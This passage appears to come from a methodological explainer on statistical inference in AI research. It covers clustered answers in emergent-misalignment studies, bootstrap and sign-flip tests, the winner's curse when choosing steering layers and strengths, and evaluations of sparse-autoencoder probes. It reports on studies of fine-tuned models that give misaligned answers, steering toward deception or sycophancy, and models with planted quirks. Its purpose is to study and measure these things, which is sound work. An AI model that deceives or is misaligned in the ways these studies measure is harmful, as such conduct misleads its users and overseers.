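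If answers clustered to the same extent in the mixture experiment, the answers to its 52 prompts would be equivalent to about 110 independent answers. The unpaired p-value for the difference between 26.9% and 41.0% would then be about 0.03 instead of 0.12. That is still weak evidence, because 41.0% was the highest of 13 rates and a fair test would have to account for picking the highest.

Using the number of prompts as the sample size is also too cautious if the claim is only about those 52 prompts, because the prompts are then fixed, like the ten positions in the introspection study.

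### No misaligned answers out of 2,100

With the persona subspace removed, none of the 2,100 answers was misaligned. The study's cluster bootstrap therefore gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval's upper limit is 0.2% if the answers are independent and 4.4% if the effective sample size is 83.

The 4.4% limit covers the worst case, in which a question either always triggers misalignment or never does. In that case, 83 clean questions can't rule out that about one in 23 similar questions would trigger it, however many times Nadaf asked each one. With 51 different questions, the limit would be 7.0%. An effective sample size of 175 would give 2.1%, but the 175 comes from the model with ordinary fine-tuning, and a set of zeros can't show how its answers cluster, so the prompt count seems the safer choice. All three limits are far below 27.7%.

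The bootstrap is still unreliable when a single answer is misaligned. In a variant with two passes over the training data, the study reports a rate of 0.024%, which is what one misaligned answer would give among 50 answers to each of 83 prompts. The bootstrap interval is 0% to 0.07%, narrower than the one for 2,100 independent answers without any failures. The 0.07% comes from resamples that drew the prompt with the misaligned answer three times.

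### What repeated answers buy

Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts. Suppose there are n questions with K answers each. Then

**variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n.**

The first part is how much the true rate differs from question to question. The second is how much answers to the same question vary around that question's rate. Repeating the same questions shrinks only the second part, while adding new questions shrinks both.

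In Miller's example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. Using two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The interval for the financial fine-tune implies similar variances, roughly 0.085 between prompts and 0.115 within them. With one answer to each of the 83 prompts, the margin of error would have been about 9.6 points. The study's margin was 6.6 points, and unlimited answers per prompt would have reduced it only to about 6.3.

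Other researchers have spread their answers over more prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts with eight answers each, and found that 26.8% of answers were misaligned after training on medical advice, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. This table shows how much information the same 1,344 answers would give in different designs, if prompts varied as much as Nadaf's.

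| Prompts | Answers to each | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 168 | 20 points |
| 84 | 16 | 6.5 points |
| 168 | 8 | 4.8 points |
| 1,344 | 1 | 2.4 points |

Writing 1,344 good prompts is a lot of work, so 168 may be a reasonable compromise.

Repeated answers are useful when the researcher cares about individual questions. If 20 of 50 answers to one question are misaligned, the interval for the misalignment rate is 28% to 54%, whereas two out of four would leave the rate very uncertain. The rates for individual questions can matter more than the average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate on the standard questions may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately.

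Miller advises against removing the variation within questions by making the model always choose its most likely next token, unless that setting is itself the object of study. A question that gets a bad answer 60% of the time might then get one every time, while a question at 40% might never get one. In his true-or-false example, the setting triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the answer is a single token, a researcher can instead read its probability directly, which removes the random part without changing the model's behaviour.

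### Inference from eight questions

Many studies of emergent misalignment still pool the answers to the eight standard questions. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, fine-tuned a model on aesthetic preferences and asked each question 150 times. Of the 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned, a rate the paper calls comparable to earlier ones such as 4.0%. The Wilson interval is 4.5% to 7.6% if the 918 answers are treated as independent, and 0.6% to 40% if the sample size is taken to be the eight questions. The second interval is probably far too wide, but a reader can't do better without the rate for each question. The 54 answers show that this kind of training can produce misaligned answers to at least some questions, but not that it does so about as often as other training.

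For the models trained on code, Nadaf gives intervals based on the eight questions. One model trained on insecure code gave 21 misaligned answers out of 400, or 5.3%. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 3.5% to 7.9%, while resampling the questions gives 0% to 15.3%. We would expect those wider limits if a single question had produced about 20 of the 21 misaligned answers, because around a third of resamples would leave that question out and a few would include it three times.

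Even the second interval is probably too narrow, because a *percentile bootstrap*, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled results, has two faults when there are few clusters. First, it treats the sample as the whole population, which shrinks the standard error by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) for n clusters (Hesterberg 2014, *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*). Second, it doesn't allow for the standard error being an estimate. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

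This table shows the combined effect for clusters whose averages follow a normal distribution. Its last column is for the sign-flip test described below.

| Clusters | t multiplier | Percentile width / t width | Percentile coverage | Smallest sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 63% | 85% | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 78% | 89% | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 82% | 90% | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 91% | 93% | 0.000002 |
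| 52 | 2.01 | 97% | 94% | negligible |

The introspection study's bootstrap over ten injection positions gave an interval of 32.3% to 42.6% for one of Qwen's rates. Correcting for both faults would widen this to about 32% to 44%. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb from economics that standard clustered methods need about 50 clusters. It adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at the 5% level wrongly reject a true hypothesis 8% to 12% of the time. Nadaf's 52 and 83 prompts are enough by this rule, if each prompt is a different question.

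The t correction doesn't help much with the code model. If one question had 20 misaligned answers, another had one and the other six had none, the t interval would run from −6.5% to 17%. The correction assumes roughly normal averages, and these are far from normal. Printing the eight rates would be more informative than either interval.

A *sign-flip test* avoids the normal assumption when two models answer the same prompts:

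1. Compute the difference between the models' rates on each prompt, and average the differences.
2. Flip the sign of each difference at random and compute the average again.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of flipped averages at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the models don't differ, each difference was as likely to be positive as negative. The test requires the prompts to be independent and the differences to be symmetric around zero under that hypothesis.

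Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs. Even if all eight have the same sign, that pattern and its mirror image are at least as extreme as the data, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/256, or about 0.008. Collecting more answers per question doesn't lower this limit. With many prompts there are too many patterns to list, so Nadaf draws 10,000 at random and counts the real one as an extra draw, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/10,001. Several of the study's results have exactly this p-value, which means that no random pattern was as extreme as the data and that the true p-value could be far smaller.

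The limit matters for the code experiment. Betley originally found that training on insecure code causes misalignment and that training on the same code in an educational setting mostly doesn't. At the end of Nadaf's training runs, the order was reversed, with 47 of 1,200 answers misaligned after insecure code and 87 of 1,200 after educational code. Treating the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0004 for this reversal. But three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned answer from any model, so their differences are zero and flipping their signs changes nothing. With only five questions left, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁵, or about 0.06, so no result could have been significant at the 5% level. Nadaf says only that the original order is absent and "if anything reversed", which seems right.

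The *wild cluster bootstrap* applies the same idea more generally. To test a proposed value for an average, it subtracts that value from each cluster's result. It then multiplies each remainder by +1 or −1 at random and recomputes the t statistic, repeating these two steps thousands of times. The values that the test doesn't reject form a confidence interval. According to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to practice, such methods are often much more reliable than the standard formulas. For a difference averaged over equally weighted prompts, the wild bootstrap gives the same p-value as the sign-flip test, so its smallest possible p-value is also the same.

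The method has limits in more complicated analyses. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), its known guarantees for a small number of clusters require the explanatory variables to be distributed similarly in every cluster. A plain average has no explanatory variables, so this mostly concerns regressions. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that the method can fail when a few clusters are so extreme that the variance is infinite. This can't happen with rates, which lie between 0% and 100%, but it might with totals from clusters of very different sizes.

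### New training runs

Fine-tuning involves randomness too, such as the order of the examples, so a second run with the same data gives a slightly different model. Resampling prompts does not measure this variation.

Nadaf trained three models on insecure code, and their final rates on the eight questions were 5.3%, 4.3% and 2.3%. For a claim about what this training does to a model on these questions, the unit is the training run, so the sample size is three. The average is 3.9%, and the t multiplier for three runs, 4.30, gives an interval of 0.1% to 7.7%. Some of the variation between runs comes from randomness in the answers, but three runs are too few to estimate how much.

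For other results, the variation between runs is negligible. Nadaf's main evidence about spreading bad data is the log-probability of fixed misaligned answers, averaged over 52 prompts. The model trained on all four subjects scored 12.6 units higher than one made by adding the weight changes from four separately trained models. The interval, 9.3 to 16.0, includes a term for variation between training runs. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 0.2 units, while the interval corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7. Variances add, so the extra term hardly widens the interval. The 0.2 comes from six sets of two or three runs, and Nadaf assumes that the models trained only once vary by the same amount.

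In the main experiment, removing random directions left the rate at 27.5% over 2,100 answers, 83 prompts and three training runs. Every run used the same random subspace, which Nadaf notes is one draw from the possible controls. One draw gives little information about how much the result would vary with other random subspaces.

### Where the study breaks its own rule

One analysis in the study treats rows as independent even though they share prompts. Nadaf deleted a direction from the model's weights to see whether this would reduce misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to write in the voice of a bad character. It didn't (p = 0.43).

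A high p-value doesn't show that an effect is small, so Nadaf also ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the whole 95% interval lies inside a range of effects chosen in advance as too small to matter, here 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. The interval was −0.33 to 0.14, so the test passed. But the 195 rows for misalignment came from 75 prompts, and the 120 rows for bad characters came from 24 items. Widening the interval by √(195/75), or 1.6, would give roughly −0.48 to 0.28, which extends below the range. The lower end also falls outside the range in Nadaf's own calculation by prompt. Nadaf can still report finding no selective effect, but can't claim that any such effect must be small. Nadaf makes this correction in the main text, although a caption in the results appendix still calls the finding an equivalence result.

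The unit of analysis also determines whether an attempt to prevent misalignment met its significance threshold. Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights in directions that earlier misaligned models had used, and set a threshold of p < 0.05 in advance. The p-value was 0.033 when tested by row but 0.052 when tested by prompt, even though the estimated effect was larger by prompt (0.65 units of log-probability instead of 0.54). Both tests were one-sided, and two-sided versions would give roughly 0.07 and 0.10.

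## Steering experiments: choosing the layer and strength from a grid

Anyone who steers a model has to decide which layers to change and how strongly. Researchers usually try many combinations, and the setting they report in the abstract is one they selected because it worked.

### Three methods at layers chosen for one of them

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of computing steering directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, treating a situation as high-stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The simplest direction, the *difference of means*, runs from the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it. The other two come from logistic regression, with one version weighting all tokens equally and the other learning which tokens to weight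 most.

Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by steering one layer at a time with the difference of means, at strength 1. This strength moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. The model then judged whether a transcript without the behaviour showed it. The effect is the shift towards "yes", scaled so that 0 is no change and 1 is the whole gap between transcripts without and with the behaviour. The model has 32 layers and therefore 28 blocks of five neighbouring layers. They took the block with the largest total effect on training data, which was layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for the other behaviours. They then steered all five layers at once with each of the three directions, on held-out transcripts and at six strengths from −2 to 2.

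This table shows the effects at strength 2.

| Test transcripts | Difference of means | Logistic regression, learned weights | Logistic regression, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same format as training | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Deception, role-play | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 1.34 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The order changed for sycophancy. On mathematics questions, the direction with learned weights had an effect of 0.77 at strength 2, while the difference of means had an effect of −0.92 at strength 1, opposite in sign to the intended effect.

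Bajwa and Poesio disclose that using the difference of means to choose the block is a "mild bias" towards that method. Luck in the sweep can't inflate the table, because the test transcripts were new. But the block may suit the difference of means better than the other directions, and new transcripts don't remove that advantage. On the high-stakes conversations, the direction with learned weights would have to be twice as effective at some other block to match the difference of means. That seems like a large improvement, but nobody can rule it out without sweeping the layers for that direction too. The paper also gives no intervals for the steering effects.

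The sycophancy result is safer because it runs against the bias. The sweep may also have given the difference of means little help there. The researchers steered single layers in the sweep but five at once in the comparison, and at strength 1 steering all five made the model's text barely coherent. The study's detection results also run against the bias. The researchers also used the difference of means to choose the layer for detecting each behaviour, yet logistic regression with equal weights detected deception and high stakes better on new kinds of text.

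So support is uneven for the paper's claim that one method reads a behaviour best and another writes it best. For deception and high stakes, the reading result holds despite the bias, but the writing result could be partly due to it. "Writes best" also refers only to the model's judgement of a transcript. When the model wrote its own replies to these new kinds of text, steering hardly changed how deceptive or urgent the replies were.

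### The winner's curse

If Bajwa and Poesio had reported the effects from the sweep itself, the *winner's curse* would probably have made the best block look better than it was, because a block can rank first partly through lucky measurements.

In an invented example, a researcher tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, each on 50 independent cases, and every combination has a true success rate of 20%. Any one combination has only about a 3% chance of 16 or more successes (32%), but the chance that at least one of the 20 does that well is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

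The average score of the winner follows from the same reasoning. Let F(x) be the probability that one setting has at most x successes. All 20 have at most x with probability F(x)²⁰, so the expected number of successes for the best setting is

**Σ over x from 0 to 49 of [1 − F(x)²⁰].**

For 50 cases and a true rate of 20%, the sum is 15.5 successes, or 31%. The researcher would report a 31% success rate, but the method would work on 20% of new cases.

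A normal approximation gives nearly the same answer and is easier to adapt. The standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8/50) = 5.7 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an excess of 1.87 × 5.7 = 10.6 points. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of settings, so the excess would be 6.6 points with five settings and 14 points with 100. Adding cases has a larger effect, and going from 50 to 200 per setting would halve the excess. If the cases are related, the formula should use the clustered standard error. With a design effect of 3, the winning setting would score about 38% on average.

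### Shared prompts and real differences

Researchers normally test every setting on the same prompts, which reduces the winner's curse. If the prompts happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, but the same setting still wins. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits each score's error into a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to that score. Only the specific part contributes to the curse. If each score has standard error e and any two scores' errors have correlation r, the specific part has standard deviation e√(1 − r), and the excess is √(1 − r) times what it would be with independent errors.

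Real differences between settings also help. Let s be the standard deviation of the true rates. The scores then vary because of both s and the separate errors, and on average only the share s²/(s² + e²(1 − r)) of the winner's lead over the mean is real. The rest is the overstatement:

**overstatement = 1.87 × e²(1 − r) / √(s² + e²(1 − r)).**

This table applies the formula to 20 settings with an average true rate of 20% and 50 cases each.

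| True rates | Prompts | Winner's score | Winner's true rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 20% | separate | 30.6% | 20.0% | 10.6 points |
| all 20% | shared, r = 0.5 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 7.5 points |
| all 20% | shared, r = 0.9 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 3.3 points |
| s = 10 points | separate | 41.5% | 36.3% | 5.2 points |
| s = 10 points | shared, r = 0.5 | 40.1% | 37.3% | 2.8 points |

Neighbouring layers and similar strengths probably give much the same answers, so the example of 20 tied settings on separate prompts is close to the worst case. The winner's score is still imprecise when the settings share prompts, because with r = 0.9, luck in the choice of prompts moves all the scores up or down together by about 5 points.

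In the triage study, the 19 corrections out of 79 (24%) came from the best of five strengths. If all five had worked equally well, the highest correction rate would have been about 5 percentage points too high. But a lower strength corrected only 5 of the 79, so the strengths seem to differ a lot, and luck in choosing among them probably accounts for little of the 24%.

Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a version if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 items, they were 1 to 5 points higher. A researcher who keeps adjusting a steering setting against the same few prompts is doing something similar by hand.

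### Why the usual interval fails

Suppose 20 settings all have a true success rate of 20%, and the best one has 16 successes out of 50. Its 95% Wilson interval is 20.8% to 45.8%, which misses the true rate. The best setting's interval contains the true rate only when that setting has 15 successes or fewer, which happens 53% of the time instead of the nominal 95%.

The interval is centred on a score that is about 11 points too high on average. It is also about twice as wide as the variation in the winner's score justifies. The best of 20 scores varies less than any one of them, with a standard deviation of about 3 points from search to search, while the usual formula gives a standard error of about 6.5. Despite the extra width, the interval misses the true score nearly half the time because its centre is too high.

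One safe solution is to use an interval wide enough to hold for all 20 settings at once, since it then holds for whichever one is selected. This means replacing 1.96 with 3.02 in the Wilson formula, which gives 16% to 53% for 16 of 50. This interval covers the true rate, but its centre is still too high, and it is too wide to help much in deciding whether the method works.

### Settings fixed on other data

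A researcher can avoid most of this by choosing the setting on data she doesn't report. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied *function vectors*, steering directions that should make a model perform a task such as translating English words into Spanish. Their prompts contained worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. For each of two models, they used calibration data to choose a task, a layer and a strength, then tested that setting on 64 new prompts.

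Effects were measured as a percentage of the gain from copying in the activations of an unshuffled prompt, at the last token, in the chosen layer and every later one. Steering achieved 54% of that gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Copying the activation in the chosen layer alone achieved 1.4% in Qwen (interval 0.5% to 2.3%) and −1.5% in Llama (−4.1% to 0.5%). Steering can therefore succeed without recreating the activation that the model naturally has at that layer when it does the task.

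These intervals need no correction for the search, because the 64 prompts played no part in it, but they describe only one selected task and layer per model. Shih and colleagues point out that they chose settings with a strong effect, so their experiment investigates how steering works when it is effective and doesn't measure how often that happens. That is the right choice for their question, because successful steering can't be studied at a setting where it fails. But it means that 54% and 82% are not estimates of how well function vectors typically work, and no interval around them could correct for that.

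Another experiment in the same paper shows that a strength chosen on training examples can work almost as well on held-out ones. The researchers chose the strength of a function vector this way, and it gave the intended result 65.6% of the time on the training examples and 64.3% of the time on the held-out examples.

### A separate strength for each model

Sometimes it would be unfair to compare models at a single layer and strength. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained *model organisms*, models with a planted quirk such as a preference for Italian food. They compared seven training methods to see which made the quirk easiest to find. In one test, they steered each model along the average difference between its activations and those of the original model. A language model that hadn't been told about the quirk read the resulting text and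 guessed what it was, and another scored the guess from 1 to 5.

Szablewski and colleagues gave each model the largest strength that kept its text coherent. They chose the strength by coherence rather than by how well the guesser did, so the choice doesn't produce a winner's curse in the scores. However, two models with different scores may also have had different strengths, so the researchers made an informal check using common strengths. Using the smallest strength in each family of models tended to lower the high scores, while using the largest didn't raise the low ones.

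They conclude that the check supports using individual strengths. It does suggest that the low-scoring models weren't simply steered too weakly. But the largest strength in the family was, by definition, too strong for some models to stay coherent, so it isn't surprising that their scores didn't rise. Lower strengths reduced the high scores, so strength clearly matters. Some of the difference between training methods could still come from how strongly a model can be steered before it becomes incoherent, which the researchers suggest studying in future work.

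Choosing the best layer produces a winner's curse here. The study reports each model's best score over three layers for steering, and over two for *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. The researchers say the oracle intervals, computed at the best layer, don't account for this selection. If the layers were equally good, the best score would be too high by about 0.85 standard errors on average with three layers, and by about 0.56 with two. The bias is similar for every model, so much of it should cancel in comparisons. This bias also can't explain the largest gaps, such as the one between directly trained models, where activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time, and models that learned it from another model's answers, where they identified it 16.3% of the time.

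Using one layer for every quirk would have been simpler but might have distorted the comparison. Steering revealed the Italian-food quirk best at the middle layer, while the fixation on submarines was easier to find at later layers.

### Reporting the whole grid

A paper can also report the result in every cell of its grid. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most and then check the label by steering at one typical strength. In a small Qwen model, they tested a feature that activated on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". At each strength, the model gave 12 answers to each of 8 questions about itself.

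| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as broken text | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Suppressing the feature at strength −1000 removes disclaimers, but strengthening it removes them too. At +500, the model often switched to a contemplative voice instead. "The AI disclaimer feature" is therefore a poor description of what the feature does, but readers of a paper that reported only the −1000 result would not be able to tell.

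The full grid also makes luck easier to spot. A high score with low scores on both sides may be an accident, while a steady rise over several strengths is unlikely to be one. The precision of each score still depends on the prompts. For the score of 87.5%, the Wilson interval is 79.4% to 92.7%, but resampling the eight questions gives 77.1% to 96.9%.

Even when the grid is printed, anyone can still pick out its most striking cell. To guard against this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen preregistered a rule for when a feature counts as switching from one coherent behaviour to another, and applied it to all 50 of their top-ranked Qwen features. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected after reading the text. It didn't flag the disclaimer feature, their main example in Qwen. With that feature steered at +500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of repetitive phrasing, compared with 89 of 96 without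 steering. The usual detector of broken text flagged none of the answers at +500.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner switch in a Gemma model, where steering raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100% and left the text coherent. A lucky choice of grid cell can't plausibly produce a change that large. But we can't tell from the two examples how common such switches are, and they don't estimate this.

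### Holding out prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose the setting on some prompts and report its score on the others. The split has to be by prompt, because if a researcher divided each prompt's ten token positions between the two sets, a prompt that is easy for one setting would both help that setting get chosen and raise its test score.

Holding out 25 of the 50 cases raises the standard error of the final score from 5.7 to 8.0 points. It also makes the researcher more likely to choose a worse setting. Suppose one setting works 20% of the time and another 30%, and she tests them on separate prompts. With 50 cases each, she picks the worse one about 12% of the time, and with 25 each, about 21%. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied this trade-off for experiments that compare several treatments and deploy the best. Splitting the data increases what they call *regret*,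 the true success lost by choosing the wrong treatment.

*Cross-fitting* recovers some of the precision lost by splitting the data. The researcher chooses the layer and strength on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two test scores. If the two halves lead to different settings, the average describes the search procedure rather than any single setting.

*Nested cross-validation* extends this to experiments that also fit something, such as a probe or a steering direction. With five outer folds, it works like this:

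1. Set aside one fifth of the prompts.
2. Divide the remaining prompts into inner folds. Fit the direction on all but one of them, score every layer and strength on the one left out, and repeat until each inner fold has been the test set.
3. Take the setting with the best average score, refit the direction on all the remaining prompts, and test it on the fifth that was set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four fifths and average the five test scores.

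No prompt is then used to test a direction or setting that it helped to fit or choose. The triage study broke this rule by computing its steering direction from the same 144 hazards it tested. Nested cross-validation can take a lot of compute, because it repeats the fitting and the search for every outer fold. But if the directions come from other data and the researcher has saved every setting's result on every prompt, the outer loop needs no new model runs. She only has to reselect the best setting for each outer fold, using the saved results for that fold's training prompts. The five test scores aren't independent, because their training sets overlap, so their spread doesn't give a reliable standard error.

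### A fresh run

After a search, a researcher can freeze the winning setting and run it on new prompts. This is the easiest remedy to explain, and it often takes fewer runs than expected. The search in the example took 20 × 50 = 1,000 runs, while estimating a rate near 20% to within 5 points takes about 250 runs of one setting.

The selected setting has to be tested on new prompts, because rerunning the old ones would keep whatever chance advantage they gave it. A small fresh set removes this bias but leaves plenty of noise. Hu and Tang recommend scoring both the original and the final instruction on items never used for selection. With 64 such items, the average error in the reported gain disappeared, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A fresh set can also be used only once, because trying the second-best setting on it after a disappointing result makes those prompts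 part of the search.

### Repeating the selection inside the bootstrap

If new data are impossible, a researcher can estimate the winner's curse from the old data. An ordinary bootstrap of the winning setting ignores the search, so the selection has to happen again in every resample:

1. Draw 50 prompts with replacement, keeping all 20 settings' results for each prompt.
2. Find the best setting in this resample.
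3. Subtract that setting's score in the full data from its score in the resample.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The average difference estimates the overstatement, and subtracting it from the reported score gives a corrected one.

Skipping step 3 and reporting the middle 95% of the resampled winners' scores would make the overestimate worse, because the original scores already contain luck and every resample adds more. For the 20 tied settings on separate prompts, the resampled winners would average about 35%, further from 20% than the original 31%.

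Even the full procedure corrects too little when settings are tied. The bootstrap uses the observed scores as the true rates, so differences that are only noise count as real, and real differences make the overstatement smaller. In the example, noise gives the observed scores a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Putting s = e into the formula for the overstatement gives a correction of 7.5 points instead of the correct 10.6, so the corrected score is still about 3 points too high. Larger samples don't solve this. Berman and colleagues explain that the standard bootstrap is inconsistent at an exact tie, because the maximum of two averages has a kink where they are equal.

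Several variants of the bootstrap fix this in theory, including one that draws fewer cases than the data contain. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, this variant could overcorrect badly when the resamples were small, because small resamples are noisier and exaggerate the winner's curse. With resamples of 10 prompts, the correction in the example would be more than 20 percentage points, and a method that works 20% of the time would appear to work less than 10% of the time. There is no established rule for choosing the resample size. An interval for the corrected score also requires a bootstrap inside the bootstrap, which is slow.

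### Formal corrections

*Shrinkage* pulls every score towards the average of all the settings, and pulls harder when noise explains more of the spread. In the example, noise explains nearly all of it, so the winner would end up close to 20%. Hu and Tang found that their winners' average lead differed from its value on new items by 5.0 points without shrinkage and by at most 0.6 points with it. The method assumes that the true rates cluster around a common value. In steering grids, most settings often do nothing and a few work well, so shrinkage could make a good setting look worse than it is.

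*Conditional inference* asks how the winner's score would be distributed given that it won. If the runner-up scored 30%, the winner must have scored more than 30%, so its score follows the part of a normal curve above that point. The corrected estimate is the true rate for which the observed score would be the median of this cut-off curve. These are the results for a winner with 16 successes out of 50, with settings tested on separate prompts and a standard error of 5.7 points:

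- If the runner-up had 10 successes, the corrected estimate is still about 32%, because a clear winner needed little luck.
- If the runner-up had 15 successes, the estimate falls to about 22%, and the 95% interval runs from an impossible −27% up to 42%.

The second interval excludes almost no values below 42%, and it would be even wider if the selected setting had beaten the others by less. Berman and colleagues describe a hybrid method by Andrews and others that limits the width by keeping the interval inside a wide one that is valid for all the settings at once. Here, it would keep the lower end above about 11%.

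Berman and colleagues compared these and other methods in simulations with two treatments and 20 to 100 observations, and no method was best throughout. To minimise average bias, they recommend cross-fitting when the treatments are similar and no correction when one is clearly better, meaning by about 0.8 standard deviations of a single outcome. For success rates, that is roughly the difference between 20% and 56%. The difference between 20% and 30% is only about 0.2 standard deviations, so the settings in many steering grids probably count as similar.

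For intervals with small gaps, they recommend the hybrid method or their own new method based on *empirical likelihood*, which tests each candidate value by reweighting the data to fit it. With yes-or-no outcomes and small samples, intervals from sample splitting and the hybrid method contained the true value too rarely, while those from empirical likelihood contained it at close to the target rate. Most steering results are yes-or-no outcomes from small samples, which is a good reason to be careful with the hybrid method. The formal corrections seem most useful for reading old papers whose experiments can't be rerun. A researcher who still has access to the model can usually do better with a fresh run.

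### Tuning the baseline too

Suppose a researcher reports the best of 20 settings for her new method and compares it with an older method at its default setting. If every setting of both methods works 20% of the time, the new method will appear about 11 percentage points better on average. A fresh run of the best setting removes this advantage.

Testing on fresh prompts doesn't remove the advantage of having searched. In the fourth row of the table of overstatements, the true rates differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, and the best of 20 settings has a true rate of about 36%. If the older method has the same range of true rates but its default is an average setting, it will score about 20%. The new method will then score about 16 points higher on fresh prompts, with a valid interval, although the two methods are equally good. The comparison correctly describes the two settings, but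 it doesn't show which method is better.

Bajwa and Poesio's comparison has a mild form of this problem. They could fix it by sweeping the layers separately for each direction on the training transcripts and testing each direction at its own best block. That would take two more sweeps per behaviour.

The study by Shih and colleagues has a similar asymmetry, since they chose the layer and strength for the function vector and then tested other directions of the same size at those settings. In Qwen, three of those directions had effects of 61% to 67% of the reference, compared with the function vector's 54%. Because the search favoured the function vector, this is fairly strong evidence that its direction isn't special in Qwen. In Llama, the function vector reached 82% and no other direction exceeded 9%. That gap is very large, but the search favoured the function vector here too, and the other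 directions might have had larger effects at another layer.

Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for each method, on the same prompts, and choosing the best one by the same rule. The settings themselves can differ, because a strength that suits one direction can be far too weak or too strong for another. A baseline with nothing to tune, such as the unsteered model, needs no search, but the tuned method must then be scored on prompts that weren't used to tune it. The number of tries is harder to equalise when papers compare sets of methods, because a larger set has more chances to produce the best score.

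## Tests of sparse autoencoders: choosing the method and the positions

If the features in a sparse autoencoder match real concepts, they should be useful. Some researchers test this by comparing probes trained on the features with probes trained on raw activations. Others remove one feature at a time and measure how much the model's output changes. Both tests depend on choices that researchers can't settle by running more trials, such as which methods to compare and which token positions to measure.

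### Adding autoencoders to a toolkit

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. The baselines were five standard kinds of probe that used the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks. The autoencoder probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. There were six of these probes, one for each combination of feature count and three autoencoder sizes.

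The score was the *AUC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

A researcher with a new task would probably train several probes and keep the one that did best on validation data. The study imitates this on each dataset:

1. Train the baselines, trying ten settings of each, and pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data.
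2. Measure its AUC on test data.
3. Add the autoencoder probes to the set, pick again on validation data, and measure the new winner's AUC on test data.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The difference is the gain from having autoencoders available. If a baseline still scores best on the validation data, both selected probes are the same and the gain is exactly zero.

This procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data. Two of the five conditions lack such data, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one autoencoder probe.

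| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result for autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | up to 1,024 training examples | two sets | slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | two sets | no average gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | two sets | no average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong training labels | 0% to 50% flipped | two probes | no average gain at any level |
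| Altered test texts | 8 datasets | two probes | often worse |

With plenty of data, validation selected an autoencoder probe on only 14 of the 113 datasets, so the gain was zero on the other 99. Even if autoencoders had added 0.01 to the AUC on each of the 14, the average gain across all 113 would have been only 0.0012. That is the right average for somebody deciding whether to use autoencoders at all, but it is a poor measure of how good the probes are on the datasets where they are selected.

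When data was scarce, the researchers selected autoencoder probes by validation score for up to 40 datasets. Many of these selections were ties, because several probes scored perfectly on the few validation examples, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the autoencoder. The result for the smallest amounts of data therefore depends partly on the tie-breaking rule.

The last row of the table is based on eight datasets, three of which the researchers altered by translation. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" perfectly in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French. This explains one failure well, but a different mix of alterations, with fewer translations, could have given a different average.

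### Why the choice has to use validation data

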